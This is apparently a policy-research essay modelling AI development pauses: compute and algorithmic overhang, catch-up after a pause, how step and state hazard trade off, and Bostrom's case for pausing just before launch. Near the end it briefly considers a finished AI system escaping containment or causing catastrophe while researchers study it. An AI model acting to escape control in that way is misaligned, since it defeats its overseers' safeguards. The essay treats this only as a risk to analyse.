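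In the strictest version, the developer spends all the spare compute on safety until the takeoff period ends in month 30. It normally spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, and Gan assumes that a month of research at that level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Spending twenty times as much makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. A month at this faster rate removes about 21 percent of later hazard, which halves it every 2.9 months.

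Gan aims to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month, a monthly risk of about 4.8 percent, without delaying any capability by more than a year. The strict version can do this even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, in which case the total probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. If safety research is as productive as assumed, that probability is 2 percent under the strict version and 75 percent under full-speed development.

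Customers get nothing for the first 30 months. They lose all the services they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is so much smaller because services improve quickly. At full speed, the first five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two.

A version that takes less value from customers is possible if the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes. The developer learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year value and about half of two-year value. The risk is 8 percent, but if safety research were any less productive than assumed, the hazard would exceed the limit before the end of the takeoff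 period.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Gan derives his estimate from the AI Futures Project's judgment that good risk regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats that reduction as the effect of a twelve-month pause during which compute does not grow. If the true productivity is less than 57 percent of his estimate, no policy can both keep the hazard below the limit and meet the one-year deadline.

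Early lessons also have to remain useful for later models. If half of that knowledge were lost over the takeoff period, even the strict version would need more productive research than the scenario assumes. Gan also tests a simpler twelve-month safety pause in a case where half the knowledge is lost but research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best time to start would then be month 9.2, which would lower the risk by 48 percentage points. Starting immediately would lower it by 45, so learning early would still achieve most of the benefit.

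The strict version has a financial problem that Gan's model leaves out. A developer with no customers for two and a half years would have to pay for compute that doubles every six months. If its compute grew half as fast during the learning year, it would need a quarter of its total for the replay instead of an eighth, leaving less for safety. The cheaper version reduces this problem, but the developer would still have no customers for 7.5 months.

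Regulators would also have to make sure the spare compute went to safety. The AI Futures Project thinks most research will mix safety with capabilities. It suggests that companies publish the work they do with their safety compute, so they would have to share any capability gains with competitors. But even an honest developer could end the replay at any time. It would double its speed by raising the share of compute for capabilities research from one eighth back to one half.

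### Choosing between safety and an earlier finish

A developer can't use the same compute for safety research and for catching up. The table compares several policies in Gan's scenario, assuming that safety research is as productive as he expects.

| Policy | Takeoff period ends | Net delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | month 18 | none | 75% |
| No pause; extra safety compute comes from customers | month 18 | none | 51% |
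| Twelve-month safety pause from month 1.5, then catch-up | month 23.6 | 5.6 months | 20% |
| Twelve-month safety pause, then replay with spare compute for customers | month 30 | 12 months | 15% |
| Cheaper learn-then-replay | month 25.5 | 7.5 months | 8% |
| Strict learn-then-replay | month 30 | 12 months | 2% |

The 51 percent figure comes from a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026). A developer can lower the risk without delaying AI if it takes the compute for safety from customers instead of from capabilities research. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, this would lower it to 14 percent. This reduces risk less than the pauses do, but it creates no overhang.

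After a twelve-month pause, using the spare compute to catch up ends the takeoff period more than six months earlier. Strict learn-then-replay gives up that speedup and lowers the risk from 20 percent to 2 percent. Part of that reduction comes from using compute that would otherwise have gone to customers.

By Bostrom's count, a further delay of 6.4 months would lead to about 33 million deaths, assuming superintelligence would have prevented them all. If a loss of control killed all eight billion people, each percentage point of risk would mean 80 million expected deaths. On this simple count, the extra delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The estimated reduction is 18 points, so the strict policy would still prevent more expected deaths than it caused if safety research achieved only a small part of that reduction. The benefit would be smaller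 if losing control of AI didn't kill everyone.

By Gan's measure, giving up catch-up doesn't create a bigger opening for a rival, since the longest delay after a twelve-month pause is a year with or without it. The version of learn-then-replay that makes no capability more than 7.5 months late would leave a smaller opening. A rival that needed ten months to overtake the developers could do so during a twelve-month delay but not during a 7.5-month one.

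## Whether chips, algorithms and data keep improving during a pause

Gan's assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause holds only if companies keep buying chips at the pre-pause rate. Algorithms may also stop improving, and the supply of data and skilled staff may stop growing. A one-year pause and a five-year pause need separate estimates, because companies take a year or two to change what they build and people take longer to change careers.

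### How fast the stock of chips grows

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and that the chips installed that year had 2.7 times the computing power of those installed the year before. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, the rate Gan assumes, so his assumption fits a leading developer better than the industry as a whole.

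Most of this growth comes from bigger budgets. The computing power a dollar buys grows by only about 30 percent a year, close to the rate Belrose used.

When the stock of chips has just tripled in a year, about two-thirds of its computing power is less than a year old. If a pause begins at that point and companies spend as much on chips as they did the year before, they add 2/3 × 1.3, or 87 percent, to the stock. The table extends this calculation to other levels of spending, assuming that a chip lasts five years.

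| Spending on AI chips during the pause | Stock after one year | Stock after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising as in 2025 | 2.8 times | about 150 times |
| Stays level | 1.9 times | about 8 times |
| Falls by half at once | 1.4 times | about 4 times |
| Stops | unchanged | close to zero |

The figure of 150 isn't credible because it would require spending to double every year and reach nearly 40 times its starting level, in an industry that isn't allowed to develop its most valuable product.

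Five years is a reasonable guess at a chip's useful life. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts and so keeps them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and its rental price was still rising in the last week of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Companies that couldn't replace their chips would probably run them for longer, so the bottom row of the table is too pessimistic about a five-year pause. Even so, companies couldn't rely on their existing chips throughout a long pause.

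### Whether companies would keep buying

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, by Bloomberg's count. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The $3 trillion includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it doesn't measure chips on order. But it does mean that much of the space and power for new chips is already under contract.

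The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A one-year pause would end before companies had finished all the sites they were building when it started. In a five-year pause, they would finish those sites by the end of the second year, and any construction after that would depend on decisions they made during the pause.

Those decisions would depend on who else wanted the chips. AI accounts for much more of the demand in some parts of the supply chain than in others. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned 88 percent of its revenue from data centres. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, said AI accelerators made up a mid-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue. Both shares have probably risen since, but TSMC, unlike Nvidia, has a large second market in processors for phones and laptops, whose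 buyers would keep paying for better manufacturing.

A pause on frontier research would leave most AI chips in use. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI compute. Even if they used half, and spent 64 percent of that on capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, a pause would idle about a third of the total. Their share of new chip orders is larger than their share of existing compute, because they have been growing faster than everyone else. Other buyers may also be counting on stronger models to attract the customers who will pay for their chips.

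Events in November 2026 gave some indication of how investors might react to a pause. American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections, and two days later the companies that supply those data centres lost a large part of their market value. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, attributes the fall to fears that the building boom would end prematurely. An index of semiconductor shares dropped by as much as 11.2 percent, and the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, puts the S&P 500's loss at 4.4 percent. Selling resumed later in the month, and Nvidia fell another 7 percent, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech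 sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026).

Construction responds more slowly than share prices, which can fall in a day. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in building could threaten about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. Even that sizeable cut would come two years after the vote and leave 70 percent of the additions in place. A cap on training runs might affect construction less, because the vote threatened data centres directly, while a cap would leave companies free to build them.

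Chip prices are harder to interpret. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", meaning that sellers had more servers than buyers wanted. But EconoTimes reports that in the week to 28 November, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while that of the newer B300 fell by 5.7 percent to $10.85. Customers were still buying heavily at the time. If servers can go unsold in such a market, manufacturers would have good reason to cut production once a long pause began.

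For a one-year cap on training, then, level spending is a sensible central guess, and it would nearly double the stock.

That is close to Gan's case in which compute grows half as fast and catch-up offsets 3.6 months of a twelve-month pause. Over five years, spending would probably fall gradually towards what customers of existing models could support, so a stock four to eight times as large seems more likely than the 243 times that annual tripling would produce.

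### Algorithms that need experiments

Researchers can think of new methods without many chips, but they need chips to find out which ones work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* builds a model on this dependence. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms:

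Y = F(AC).

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ determines how much additional experiments speed up research, and β determines how much harder new ideas are to find as methods improve. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the two equations, these growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

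The paper tests part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. If the paper's model is right, each tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. Across 30 data points covering a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data raised this to 95 percent. On this slope, ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

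The largest models fell slightly below the line, and the paper doesn't treat two families as decisive. A bigger limitation is that the test holds algorithms fixed. It supports the claim that more training compute makes models better, but it can't show whether algorithmic progress would slow without compute for experiments, which is what we need to know about a pause.

The forecast combines the model with OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute also diminish, as results from the largest models suggested they might, the delay for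 week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### What METR has measured since

Progress has been much faster than this forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the data behind the forecast. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, so at this pace models would reach month-long tasks in less than ten months, around September 2027, well before the date the forecast gives even without a slowdown.

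The doubling time is more certain than the September date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the September date by about four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons at 80 percent reliability. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

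Neither METR's figures nor Naam's show what happens when compute growth slows, because the forecast slowdown isn't due until about 2028. METR's figures do cast doubt on the idea that compute explains nearly all progress. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate up to 2025. But time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, and no estimate has OpenAI's compute growing that fast.

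Help from AI models is the obvious candidate to explain the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how soon a shortage of compute for experiments would hold the AI researchers back.

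### What a ban on large experiments would do

The equation for A gives a rough idea of how far algorithms would advance under different rules. The paper estimates that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, with a wide margin of error. Suppose λ and β are both one half. Their ratio is then one, which is close to the paper's estimate, and the value of one half matches the square root in Gan's model.

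| Compute for experiments during the pause | Gain in efficiency after one year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 3.5 times | about 525 times |
| Stays at its level when the pause began | 2.6 times | about 17 times |
| Falls to a tenth of that level | 1.4 times | about 4 times |
| None | none | none |

A freeze makes little difference in the first year, because researchers still have as many chips as before, but it makes an enormous difference over five years. The effect of a ban on large experiments probably falls between the second and third rows. Researchers could use the same compute for many small experiments, but some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers wouldn't learn which until after the pause.

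These figures leave out labour, which could grow a great deal if companies may use existing models for research. The formula Tadepalli uses gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute an exponent of 0.45, so a company would need about 6.6 times as much labour to offset a 90% cut in experiments. Human researchers couldn't supply that, but a company with idle chips might get it by running more copies of its AI models. The formula may overstate how well this would work, since Tadepalli also stresses that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas are right. Even so, a pause that restricts experiments but not the use of AI models as researchers could leave a much larger algorithmic overhang than the table suggests.

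### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have had to work with fewer and weaker chips, somewhat as all developers would under a cap on compute.

DeepSeek is the best-known case. According to its technical report, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024 for about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and DeepSeek's model did better on most tests. DeepSeek saved compute by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token and by doing much of the arithmetic at lower precision. Its engineers also reprogrammed part of each chip to manage communication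 between chips, which is slower on the H800 than on the H100.

The last of these was a direct response to the controls. The others would have been worth doing anyway, and American companies were making similar savings. Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in costs, and that it matched American models seven to ten months older. The comparison with Llama also overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta had chosen a simpler and less efficient design. So scarcity probably influenced which savings engineers looked for, but there is little sign that it made algorithms improve faster overall.

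Today the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones, although Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. Under the time horizon model, if Chinese developers had equally good algorithms and a ninth of the training compute, their time horizons would be about 2.7 times shorter, which is a lag of about five months at the current pace of progress measured by METR. If they also had to find all their own algorithms with a ninth of the experiments, their horizons would be seven times shorter and the lag would be about ten months. The small gap is therefore compatible with compute mattering a great deal, because progress is now so fast that a large difference in capability amounts to only a few months.

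We should be careful about applying China's experience under chip export controls to a pause. Chinese developers could read foreign research, train on the output of American models, rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. In a general pause, nobody would be ahead for others to learn from. The controls also still let Chinese companies train and sell the largest models they could manage. Their experience is good evidence that researchers with limited compute keep finding ways to use it better, but much weaker evidence that those researchers could develop the methods for a scale nobody had tried.

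### Data

A pause that left existing products on sale would let companies keep collecting data from users. If use had been doubling every year, the latest year would account for half of all the data collected by the start of the pause. If use then stayed level, the total would be 1.5 times as large after one year and 3.5 times as large after five.

However, more of the same data may not be very useful. People learn what a model can do and stop asking for what it can't, so after a year or two developers would learn little about a stronger model's abilities from their requests. Some of the data would also go out of date as software, laws and prices changed.

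Training environments might accumulate faster. These are practice tasks whose results can be checked, such as a broken program with a set of tests that a correct repair must pass. Companies can build them without training a large model, and existing AI systems can write many of them. It is harder to make tasks that suit a system stronger than any that exists. Developers normally adjust tasks by watching where the newest model fails, but a task that no current model can do might be either hard or faulty. METR has a similar problem in evaluating models, and had to devise harder tasks as models became too capable for the old ones. A five-year pause could therefore produce a very large collection of environments, an unknown share of which would need repair before use.

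### People

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to figures cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. If the company stopped hiring during a one-year pause, it would end the pause with about 62 percent of the staff it would otherwise have had. After a five-year pause, it would have about 10 percent.

Those who stayed would keep some skills in use by running products, doing small experiments and maintaining large clusters. But nobody would practise the largest training runs, where engineers deal with failures that don't occur at smaller scales. If a tenth of the people who had worked on the last such run left each year, 90 percent would remain after one year and 59 percent after five, and by then their experience would be out of date. Few newcomers would have replaced those who left if, as Heninger expects, a long ban put students off the field.

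AI makes the loss of experienced staff during a pause less serious than it would have been a few years ago. Companies would still have models that can write code and analyse experiments, as well as the code and records from earlier runs. These help most with routine engineering and least with judging which large experiment to try next, a skill people acquire by seeing how earlier ones turned out.

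### How quickly developers could use it all

Gains in chips and algorithms multiply when work resumes. If the stock of chips grows 1.9-fold during a one-year pause and algorithms become 2.6 times as efficient, a training run that uses both has about five times as much effective compute as before the pause. By the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, that roughly doubles the time horizon. This doubling would recover about 60 percent of a year's progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025, but only about 30 percent at the pace METR measures now. Developers would also have to wait for the training run, which can take months.

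The table assumes a pause that forbids the largest training runs and experiments but leaves AI products on sale. The amounts are rough judgements based on the calculations above.

| Input | After one year | After five years | How quickly developers could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about twice as many, in computing power | four to eight times as many | days if they already control the chips; months if they have to rent them or connect them for training |
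| Algorithms | 1.4 to 2.6 times as efficient, more if AI does much of the research | 4 to 17 times as efficient, more if AI does much of the research | weeks to test them at full scale, then months for a large training run |
| User data | about 1.5 times as much | about 3.5 times as much, some of it out of date | in the first training run |
| Training environments | many more | very many more, with an unknown share faulty | weeks for those that work; longer for those that need a stronger model to check them |
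| Skilled people | about the same number | fewer with experience of the largest runs | at once for those who stayed; months to rehire others and years to train new ones |

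## Whether faster progress after a pause raises the total risk

In Gan's model, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. Developers spend longer with the weak models they had when the pause began, but then pass more quickly through the later capability levels, where each month is far more dangerous. Altman and Belrose feared that such fast progress after a pause would be dangerous.

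### An early pause without any safety progress

To isolate this effect, Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero. A pause of δ months then changes the total hazard by

ΔH = δ × h(F*) − ∫ h(F) × t_0′(F) × C/(e^(γt_0(F)) + C) dF,

where the integral runs from F*, the capability at which the pause begins, to 1.

The first term is the risk added during the pause, which is the pause's length times h(F*), the monthly state hazard of the models people already have. The integral is the risk avoided afterwards, where t_0′(F) is the time developers would normally spend at each level and the fraction is the share of that time that catch-up removes, with C taken from the catch-up equation. After a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, developers save half the usual time at the first levels and 26 percent at the last. Step hazard cancels out because developers take the same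 steps with or without the pause.

In Gan's scenario, this pause adds 0.028 of hazard and avoids 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 70. A pause that starts later does worse. The changes in probability in the table are Gan's, and the hazards for the later starts were calculated with his formula.

| Start of a twelve-month pause | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard avoided afterwards | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
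|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | down 4.7 points |
| Month 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | down 3.6 points |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | none |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | up 7.7 points |

Waiting becomes so dangerous because state hazard is about 250 times as high at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. The same steep rise favors an early pause. If every level were equally dangerous, only the total time would matter, and a pause at the start would raise the risk by adding 5.2 months of exposure.

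The benefit is also smaller when takeoff is slow. If takeoff would last 36 months without a pause, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points.

If safety research achieves nothing, an early pause lowers the total risk but a slowdown raises it. In one of Gan's examples, cutting capabilities research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. Developers then spend longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones, and the risk rises by 5.4 points. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows progress most near the end of the takeoff.

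If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the slowdown lowers the risk slightly more than a twelve-month pause in which developers move their capabilities compute to safety research (58.6 points compared with 54.8). The slowdown also reserves a quarter of compute for safety.

### If risk rises faster than speed

The benefit of an early pause rests on the assumption, which Gan acknowledges, that step risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Under this assumption, developers who move twice as fast face twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so their total step risk is unchanged.

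Suppose instead that monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed. Developers have ten stages left, each normally taking a month. State hazard is 0.01 a month, and so is step hazard at normal speed. A pause adds 0.01 of hazard and lets developers work twice as fast afterwards.

| Case | Hazard while waiting | State hazard during the ten stages | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
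| Pause; step hazard proportional to speed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Pause; step hazard rises with the square of speed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Under the square rule, developers face four times the monthly step hazard for half as long, so the total step hazard doubles, and the pause raises the overall risk instead of lowering it.

The same reversal happens in Gan's scenario. The next table shows the results of both rules for a twelve-month pause at the start, with his 75 percent risk at full speed and the same assumption that safety research achieves nothing.

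| Growth of compute during the pause | Step hazard proportional to speed | Step hazard rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the base case | down 4.7 points | up 2.7 points |
| Half as fast | down 1.9 points | up 1.1 points |
| None | up 0.7 points | up 0.7 points |

Stronger catch-up increases the effect of speed in both columns. Someone who expects the base case's 6.8-month offset should also expect the danger in the top row. If companies only keep their chip spending flat, the middle row is a better guide.

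In the base case, the pause lowers total risk only if step hazard rises with speed to a power below about 1.6. The result also depends on how much of the full-speed risk is state hazard. Gan assumes half, with step hazard making up the rest. If step hazard rises with the square of speed, state hazard would have to make up more than about 62 percent of the full-speed total for the pause to lower the risk.

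One reason step hazard might rise faster than speed is that testing takes time. Suppose evaluators need two months to examine a model properly. If developers release a new model every three months, the evaluators finish in time. If developers release one every six weeks, the next model arrives before evaluators have finished examining the last. Step hazard could then jump once development passes a certain speed, instead of rising smoothly.

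Step hazard could also rise more slowly than the speed of progress if one safeguard protects against several advances. A monitoring system for three new models costs little more than a system for one, so a company might protect against all three even when they arrive together.

### The same question for technology in general

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that humanity survives. They call step risk "transition risk" and let it rise with speed to the power ζ. Since faster progress also means less time at each level, the total risk of getting from one level to another depends on speed to the power ζ − 1:

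∫ v^ζ dt = ∫ v^(ζ−1) dA,

where A is the level of technology and v is the speed at which it rises. If safety policy stays the same, faster progress lowers transition risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. Gan assumes that ζ is 1, and the square rule sets it at 2.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but it is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

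Under the square rule, a stage crossed at speed v carries a state hazard of s/v and a step hazard of c × v, where s and c are the monthly hazards at normal speed. The total is lowest when v = √(s/c). In the ten-stage example, both monthly hazards are 0.01, so normal speed is safest. If the state hazard were 0.04 a month, the safest speed would be twice normal, and if it were 0.0025, half normal.

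Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable if state risk never falls, but a twelve-month pause adds only twelve months of that risk. The safest speed of progress, even if above zero, may also be lower than the current speed. 2PM, a business publication, therefore overstates the result when it treats the paper as a refutation of calls to pause, on the grounds that waiting only lengthens exposure to danger.

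A low state risk can be a weak reason to hurry. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument for speed also assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together, including safety technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how the argument can fail when safety technology doesn't speed up with the rest. Suppose dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while independent safety work divides the danger by (1 + t)². The total hazard is then 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1. If k is 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If k is 0.8, the hazard is 5 and the chance of survival is below 1 percent. If k is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. An AI pause that lets safety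 researchers keep working is closer to this model than to a slowdown of all technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue for growth because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. With the best possible policy, this can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. They note that the result partly reflects an assumption that the same safety effort covers several risks. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

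These effects would probably do little to make a sprint after an AI pause safer. The sprint would last months, which is a short time for people to become richer, demand stricter rules and get them. A government that had just lifted a pause might also be unwilling to impose such rules.

### Research that needs time and research that needs stronger models

Safety research during a pause could easily matter more than the effect of faster progress afterward. Under the square rule, a twelve-month pause at the start of Gan's takeoff period adds 0.114 to the total hazard. Research during the pause would offset this increase if it reduced all later hazard by about 8 percent. Gan assumes that one month of ordinary safety research achieves this reduction, though nobody has measured it.

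Some safety research mainly needs time. Researchers can use existing models to work on theory, build monitoring tools and train new colleagues. This work benefits from any net delay, however fast developers move after the pause. In Gan's base case, every later capability in the takeoff period arrives at least 5.2 months late, so researchers have more time to prepare for it.

Other research needs access to more capable models, because some failures may appear only in them. Catch-up leaves less time for this work. At full speed, developers cross the upper half of the capability range, where Gan puts three-quarters of the hazard, in 2.9 months. After the pause they cross it in 2.1 months, so researchers lose more than three weeks with the most dangerous models.

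Suppose research becomes more useful by a constant percentage with each increase in capability. In the base case, a twelve-month pause followed by a sprint then leaves less useful research time than steady progress if a month with the last model is worth more than about eight months with the first. The pause adds twelve months of work on early models and catch-up removes 6.8 months, so the pause breaks even when a lost month is worth, on average, about 1.8 of the added months. Usefulness has to rise eightfold by the end to reach that average, because most of the lost months would also have gone to fairly early models.

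If compute grows only half as fast during the pause, the last month has to be worth about 40 times as much as the first before steady progress does better than a jump. But researchers may run out of useful things to do with old models. If the second half of the pause is only half as productive as the first, the base-case threshold falls from eight times to a little over three. So the objection to a jump requires both strong catch-up and either a large advantage from studying stronger systems or early research that soon becomes less productive.

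### Bostrom's multiphase model

Bostrom bases his preference for a late pause on a multiphase model, in which the rate of safety progress changes once developers have an AGI they could deploy.

| Phase | How long it lasts | Rate of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the AGI exists | until developers can deploy one | moderate |
| 2a: the AGI is ready but not deployed | perhaps weeks to months | very rapid |
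| 2b | about a year | fast |
| 2c | perhaps several years | about as in phase 1 |
| 2d | indefinitely | very slow |

During phase 1, researchers don't know exactly which algorithms or designs the AGI will use, so they can study only weaker systems and theory. In phase 2a, they can probe the finished system in confinement, change its weights and perhaps use its abilities in their own work. Progress slows later because they try the most promising ideas first.

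That is why the best wait in Bostrom's model is usually short. If decision-makers can also choose how quickly to get through phase 1, hurrying often helps because the most productive research then starts sooner. In one of his examples, the default launch date is five years away, and the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than that.

A calculation with invented rates shows the advantage of waiting at the end. Suppose launching the system would initially carry a 40 percent risk. Research cuts the remaining risk by 2 percent a month before the system exists, 15 percent a month for the first three months afterwards, and 5 percent a month after that. Development follows the timing of Gan's base case.

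| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 18 | 28% |
| Twelve-month pause at the start, then a sprint and immediate launch | month 23.2 | 25% |
| No early pause; 5.2 months with the finished system | month 23.2 | 15% |
| Twelve-month pause at the start, then a sprint and 5.2 months with the finished system | month 28.4 | 14% |

The middle two plans delay superintelligence equally, but waiting at the end lowers the risk far more. The sprint does little harm if developers can still stop before launch, since researchers then get their most productive months anyway. It does more harm if competition or impatience makes developers launch at once. Bostrom also worries that people will see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one. In this example, they would then get a 3-point reduction in risk instead of a 13-point one.

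Gan is less favourable to late pauses because he counts the danger of existing models during the wait. He values a short pause at

m × A − w,

where m is the rate at which research reduces later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the state hazard of waiting. At the start of the takeoff period, a month is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117 of hazard saved. With ordinary safety research, the value turns negative in month 15.9. Moving capabilities compute to safety postpones that only to month 16.7. By the end, the newest model alone has a state hazard of 0.6 a month, equivalent to a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month.

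Bostrom puts the main AI risk at launch, so researchers in his model can study a finished system without facing that danger. He also considers a rise in other deaths as AI approaches AGI, and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can safely contain the finished system while they study it. If they can, they should pause just before launch, but they should do more of the work earlier if the system could escape or cause a catastrophe during the study.

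The benefit of slowing progress also depends on whether the danger continues after development ends. Gan's main scenario includes hazard only until the end of the takeoff period, so knowledge gained just before then has little time to reduce the risk. If the danger continues afterwards, late research is more valuable. A rule that makes researchers use older models, which slows progress mostly near the end, then lowers the risk by 29.8 points instead of 6.8.

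### What tests on the real system can add

Researchers can also use time with the finished system to find out how dangerous it is. In another version of his model, Bostrom starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. If we ignore any safety work done before the first test, a pass would lower the estimated risk to about 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

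Passing one test is still weak evidence of safety. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass four times out of five, and the tests usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom assumes the system is tested again each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth. Under that assumption, the best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

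In this model, progress triggers the tests, so reaching AGI quickly doesn't make a developer skip them. A real company might skip them if it had been waiting for a year and its rivals were about to launch. Bostrom notes that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. To learn whether fast releases weaken testing, we would need to compare the time between releases with the hours evaluators had before each one and the serious faults people found afterwards. If faults per release rose as the gaps shortened, that would support the square rule or something like it.

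### Whether early findings carry over

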